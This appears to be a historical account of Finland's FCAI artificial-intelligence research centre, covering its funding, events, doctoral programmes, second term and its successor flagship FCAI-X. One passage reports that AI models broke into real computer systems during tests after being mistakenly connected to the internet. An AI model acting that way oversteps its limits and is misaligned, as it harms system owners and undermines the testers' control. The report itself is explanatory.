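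Models have become much broader since then. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of reasoning across many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8 per cent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. He still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had tended to assume. So Ailisto and Myllymäki were right that more parameters alone would not be enough. But they also doubted that ever larger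 networks were the right path to general AI, and developers have made much progress with such networks by improving how they train them.

The warning about opacity has held up best. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, gave up fully explaining a model's mechanisms as its main goal. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this had proven difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

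The chapter was half right about data monopoly. A few companies do lead the field, but not all of them are the ones it described. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google's newest. Of the three companies, only Google built its business on users' data and personalised advertising. Money and computing power seem to have mattered more than a private store of data.

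Each AI result now needs less energy, but total consumption is very likely still rising. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of computing today would take one unit in two years. But developers can use the savings for more training and more users, and Furman expects data centre construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. The efficiency gains are also in computing, and are little evidence of whether models can learn from small amounts of data, which was FCAI's original concern.

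Nothing has disproved the claim that a threatening general AI is unlikely to arise by accident, but that is little reassurance now that companies are trying to build general AI on purpose. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a minimal version before 2028 at more than 50 per cent. Accidents can also happen with deliberately built systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

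## Work for society, the second term and the end of flagship funding, 2019–2026

FCAI's flagship status came with a duty to benefit the economy or society, so besides doing research and advising politicians, the centre ran public events, looked for partners in companies and public bodies, and helped train doctoral students. Myllymäki was most active in the events and the advice to government, while others led the company projects.

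### Events, advice and company projects

FCAI's Impact Advisory Board first met in April 2019. According to FCAI's *Prestigious board of advisors to support the impact of the Finnish Center*, its task was to bring new viewpoints to the research agenda and advise on how the results could help business and society. The members included Risto Siilasmaa, who chaired the boards of Nokia and the security company F-Secure, and a director general from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. Myllymäki was not among the members FCAI named. The board gave the centre good connections but was hardly an independent check, because its chairman, Antti Vasara, was also chief executive of VTT.

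AI Day was an annual event by then. The third, which Myllymäki opened in November 2019, had eleven keynote talks and more than 90 posters and demonstrations. FCAI reported that someone in the audience asked David Pool of the company Curious AI how a small country like Finland could compete with the United States and China. Pool recommended managing data well and concentrating on one or two areas of research, and Myllymäki gave a similar answer five years later.

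His own area, "AI across fields", produced the AIX Forum, a series of events that began in autumn 2019. Experts from another field, the X in the name, first gave short talks about problems they hoped AI could solve, then discussed possible solutions with AI researchers on a panel. The first six events covered traffic, public services, cancer research, economics, health and shipping. Myllymäki told FCAI that people were especially grateful that the floor went "to those who need AI the most and not just to AI experts".

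The forum was for organisations that could not find what they needed among existing AI tools and were ready for a long collaboration. This was a sensible way to find research problems, and Myllymäki said that more and more FCAI researchers saw the need for such work. But the evidence of its success in early 2020 was good feedback and growing interest. FCAI did not say how many collaborations had started at the forum or how many problems had been solved.

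Myllymäki also joined a government expert group on AI and digitalisation in early 2020, as a permanent member. Sasu Tarkoma and Jaana Leikas, who chaired FCAI's ethical board, became non-permanent members. Heikki Mannila, president of the Academy of Finland, which paid for the flagship, chaired the group. According to FCAI, its leaders had contributed to the government's first AI strategy. The final report of the government's AI programme in 2019 called FCAI an excellent example of an institution that develops AI for small amounts of data. Praise from such close partners is weak evidence of FCAI's impact, but it shows that officials took the centre seriously.

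Research on AI's social effects was a separate matter, which belonged to Petri Ylikoski's AI in society programme and not to Myllymäki.

The centre offered companies joint research, staff training, access to students they might hire, and technology transfer. FCAI's *Three-year project on testing of machine learning systems launched* describes one of the larger projects, in which VTT, the University of Helsinki and six Finnish companies set out to develop ways of testing AI systems that keep changing after installation. Four researchers from VTT and the university, not including Myllymäki, led the Finnish work. Business Finland contributed €2.7 million, about a third of the amount of FCAI's first flagship grant.

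### Predicted benefits and measured ones

Some of FCAI's research could clearly benefit public services. In one project, researchers from the centre and the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare trained a neural network to predict how often elderly people would visit a doctor. Health authorities can use such predictions for risk adjustment, or paying more to providers whose patients are likely to need more care. Suppose two clinics have 1,000 patients each and share €1 million. If a model predicts 4,000 visits at one and 6,000 at the other, they would receive €400,000 and €600,000 instead of €500,000 each. If the prediction were poor, one clinic would receive too little money for the care its patients needed.

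The network made better predictions than simpler models that count past visits, even when the researchers used only a tenth of the data. This fits FCAI's aim of learning from less data, although a tenth of a national register of everyone aged 65 or over still covers many people. Yogesh Kumar, the main author, said that an accurate model could save several million dollars. However, the team wanted to add some of its model's features to existing models rather than put it into use as it was, so nobody had yet measured the possible saving.

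Jukka Corander and colleagues in Canada and Britain simulated how pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, would evolve under different vaccines, since removing some types lets others spread. In *Nature Microbiology* in 2020, they predicted that a second vaccine in adulthood could reduce disease by up to half, though no such vaccination programme existed yet. Corander also worked at the University of Oslo and the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain, so FCAI can claim only part of the credit.

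### Doctoral training and the centre's own figures

In early 2020, eleven students began doctorates on uses of AI at the University of Helsinki. Their topics included drug discovery, copyright law and the dialects of Low Saxon. The university had recruited them through its ordinary doctoral programmes, and FCAI helped choose them and offered mentoring. This work was close to Myllymäki's area, but FCAI did not describe any personal role for him.

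The much larger AI Doctoral Program followed. Part of a national pilot, it has 100 students at ten universities and includes training in innovation and entrepreneurship. FCAI (2025) reported that the programme had won an impact award from Aalto University, one of FCAI's founders, and that its students were already highly sought after, although some were only approaching the middle of their degrees. It is too early to tell whether the programme has given Finland more AI experts than it would otherwise have had.

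The fullest set of figures for the first term comes from Kaski, in *Future of AI*, a presentation about the centre and its plans. For 2019–2022 it lists:

- 2,550 peer-reviewed publications, of which 65 per cent involved international collaboration and 11 per cent involved industry
- a 22 per cent share of highly cited publications
- more than 100 doctorates and 800 master's degrees
- work with more than 100 companies.

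The researchers were productive. About 280 of the publications had an industry partner, which is decent evidence that FCAI worked with companies. Kaski's presentation does not define "highly cited", but if it means the top tenth of papers in a field, as it often does, FCAI had more than twice the expected share.

The figures are much less useful for judging what the centre itself added. Other funders must have paid for most of the research, and many of the same professors would have published without FCAI. A fair test would compare their output before and after 2019, or with that of similar researchers elsewhere. A paper written with a company also does not show that the company improved a product, and the number of doctorates does not show how many graduates stayed in Finland.

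No published outside evaluation appears to answer these questions. The closest thing is the funder's own reviews. When the Research Council of Finland assessed a later group of flagships midway through their terms, an international panel read their progress reports and a survey of their partners, and interviewed their representatives. Such a panel is independent of the researchers, but it decides whether they deserve more money and doesn't estimate what would have happened without the flagship. The Research Council of Finland's *New RCF call for applications for Finnish Flagships being prepared for 2026* (2025) describes a planned external evaluation of the whole scheme, to follow the 2026 call.

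### The second term and virtual laboratories

In January 2022 the Academy of Finland extended FCAI's flagship funding to the end of 2026 and reserved a maximum of just over €11 million for the second term. FCAI said that half of this was certain and that the Academy would grant the rest in early 2025.

Together with the first grant of €8.3 million, this makes about €19.3 million over eight years. FCAI still put its overall budget at around €250 million, so the two grants made up about 7.7 per cent of it. Divided among the 70 or so professors who work on FCAI's agenda, the roughly €2.4 million a year would be about €34,000 each per year, probably too little to employ one doctoral researcher. The grant was better suited to things that no single research group would pay for, such as joint programmes, events and recruitment.

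Kaski promised to continue the original agenda and added a new focus on virtual laboratories. These are computer models of work in a particular field, combined with AI tools that help people decide what to try next. In much research and development, a team designs something, makes it, tests it and analyses the result before designing the next version. In a virtual laboratory, the team can simulate many of these rounds and save real experiments for the most promising options.

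One of FCAI's examples is a medicinal chemist who wants to improve a chemical reaction. If the chemist can vary four conditions, such as temperature and concentration, and considers ten values of each, there are 10,000 combinations. Testing them all would take almost three years at ten experiments a day. A simulator could rule out most of them, and an AI assistant could suggest experiments based on the earlier results and the chemist's goals. This approach combines FCAI's work on simulators, uncertainty and user models.

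The main weakness is that a simulator can be wrong. If it leaves out a side reaction, the assistant may recommend a poor experiment with high confidence, so the chemist still needs real tests to correct it. Kaski listed a related problem among the field's challenges, which is that machine learning systems often fail when conditions change after deployment. He also asked how a new field could benefit from methods already developed elsewhere. Without an answer, each virtual laboratory would be a separate, expensive project.

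Another of Kaski's challenges concerned energy. He estimated the emissions from one foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, at about 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and looked for ways to combine the expertise of several. There are 120 ways to choose three models out of ten, so training a new model for every combination would release about 12,000 tonnes. Combining existing models without retraining would avoid most of that, so this work fits the wider meaning of efficiency that Myllymäki and Solin had used in 2021.

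During the second term, FCAI also played a larger part in the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine-learning groups. ELLIS had chosen Helsinki as one of its first 17 units in December 2019, with FCAI as host. The units exchange visitors and fund doctoral students, and Kaski hoped membership would make Finland more attractive to leading researchers.

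### Ground rules and small countries: the 2024 interview

From October 2023, Myllymäki spent a year on the UN Secretary-General's 39-member advisory body on AI. According to the UN, members served in a personal capacity, so he did not represent FCAI or Finland. He discussed the experience in *Even the digital world needs rules*, a December 2024 FCAI interview.

Myllymäki worried that AI would widen the divide between countries. Poorer countries had made clear at a recent UN summit that they wanted to help develop AI products, not only consume them and supply the data. Of the UN's 193 members, seven belonged to all the large international initiatives on governing AI and 119 to none. He therefore thought the UN was the natural place to include everyone. The advisory body's seven recommendations included an exchange of AI standards and a fund to support the UN's development goals.

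Myllymäki also supported European regulation, calling the AI Act and the EU's laws on data, digital services and digital markets the right thing to do. He thought it was time to take AI's disruptive effects seriously and stop acting as though "the normal rules of society don't apply in the digital world". He hoped Europe could do this without harming innovation, but said an equal and democratic playing field required ground rules.

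His tone was warmer than in 2021, when he supported the aim of the AI Act but mainly criticised its definition of AI, vague terms and paperwork. He repeated none of those criticisms in the interview, even though the final law still depends on a definition of AI. Timing explains part of the difference, because in 2021 he was advising politicians who could still influence a draft, and by December 2024 the Act was law. The UN discussions may also have affected him, since he said much of the talk there was about human rights, respect for law and cultural values.

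His underlying position seems to have changed less. In 2021 he wanted to regulate harmful uses whatever the technology, which fits with the idea that society's normal rules should apply to digital services. He was also still concerned about innovation. But nothing in the interview shows that he had once considered the law's basic design mistaken.

Myllymäki also said in the interview that he had not known that people have a fundamental human right to culture, including their language, religion and values. He thought it legitimate to worry that Californian companies might not respect matters that are political and social as well as technical. In response, he proposed that small countries build local services in their own languages and cultures, which he called "culturally diverse AIs". He pointed to Singapore, which had published a playbook on AI for small countries.

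He connected this with FCAI's research. He said that small players like Finland need to be clever when everything demands more data, computing power and other resources, and that AI requiring less data and energy was a cornerstone of the centre's work. In 2018 he had presented such methods as a way for Europe to solve problems that existing AI could not, and he now also presented them as a way for a small country to keep some independence.

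A company with customers worldwide has little commercial reason to perfect a service for a few million Finnish speakers, while researchers in Finland know the language and can work with local institutions. FCAI has reported on projects that develop speech models for languages with fewer speakers. But efficient methods give small countries only a temporary advantage if researchers publish them, because larger companies can use the same methods and still have more computers. Finland's policy has not relied on efficiency alone. The country also hosts LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, in the northern town of Kajaani.

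Myllymäki admitted it ought to be obvious that AI should respect human rights, but he thought people had to keep repeating it in different settings. AI Finland had recently named him thought leader of the year, which suggests that public speaking had become an important part of his work.

### ELLIS Institute Finland and the successor flagship

The centre's research gained a more permanent home in December 2024 with the founding of a new research institute, built on the Helsinki unit, according to FCAI's *ELLIS Institute Finland*. The institute's organisers plan to build it up until 2026, expand it from 2027 to 2031 and have it in full operation from 2032. It is the second institute in the European network, after one in Tübingen, Germany.

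The official opening was in Turku on 17 November 2025. ELLIS (2025) named Kaski as the founding director, and he also continued to direct FCAI. Aalto University coordinates the institute, and VTT has joined it. Its funding comes from the Ministry of Education and Culture, universities and private donors, including a foundation that helps pay for professorships. The ministry's annual support is closer than a flagship grant to the lasting funding Myllymäki had asked for in 2021. An institute within a network also suits his preference for research centres in several countries.

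In its first year, the institute recruited ten principal investigators to lead its research groups. Kaski's presentation had given a rough estimate of 2,000 new AI experts in Finland by 2030. That would be 200 people per group, so the estimate depends on the institute growing quickly and on companies and universities around it hiring many more people.

FCAI's flagship term ends in December 2026, and its founders had to compete for another. The Research Council of Finland opened its fifth flagship call to newcomers and to clusters whose funding was about to end, and promised both an equal chance. The Council's *RCF to open new call for applications under Finnish Flagship Programme* (2025) gives a preliminary budget of €120 million. Its *36 applications submitted to fifth Finnish Flagship call* (2026) reports that the Council set aside €60 million for the first four years.

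In November 2026 the Research Council announced six new flagships, including FCAI-X, a successor to FCAI focused on AI expertise (Suomen Akatemia, 2026). Aalto will coordinate FCAI-X, which will develop new AI methods (Aalto-yliopisto, *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa*, 2026). The University of Turku is a partner. According to the University of Oulu (Oulun yliopisto), the new flagships will run from 2027 to 2034, in two four-year periods with a review in between.

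The likely size of FCAI-X's grant can be estimated from those of the other flagships. Oulu's two flagships received about €11.7 million and €9.4 million, and the University of Turku reported just over €11 million and €7.8 million for its two. These four grants total about €40 million. If the Research Council kept to its €60 million, around €20 million remained for FCAI-X and a flagship on global health threats. An equal split would give FCAI-X about €10 million, roughly what FCAI received for its second term.

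The result is the best recent sign of outside confidence in the centre's work. Applicants had to show a convincing record of results and impact, international reviewers assessed the applications, and one in six succeeded.

Myllymäki's role in the new arrangements is uncertain. In December 2024, FCAI still described him as its vice-director and a professor at the University of Helsinki. Kaski is the only director named in the announcements of the ELLIS institute, and nothing so far confirms a post for Myllymäki in FCAI-X.
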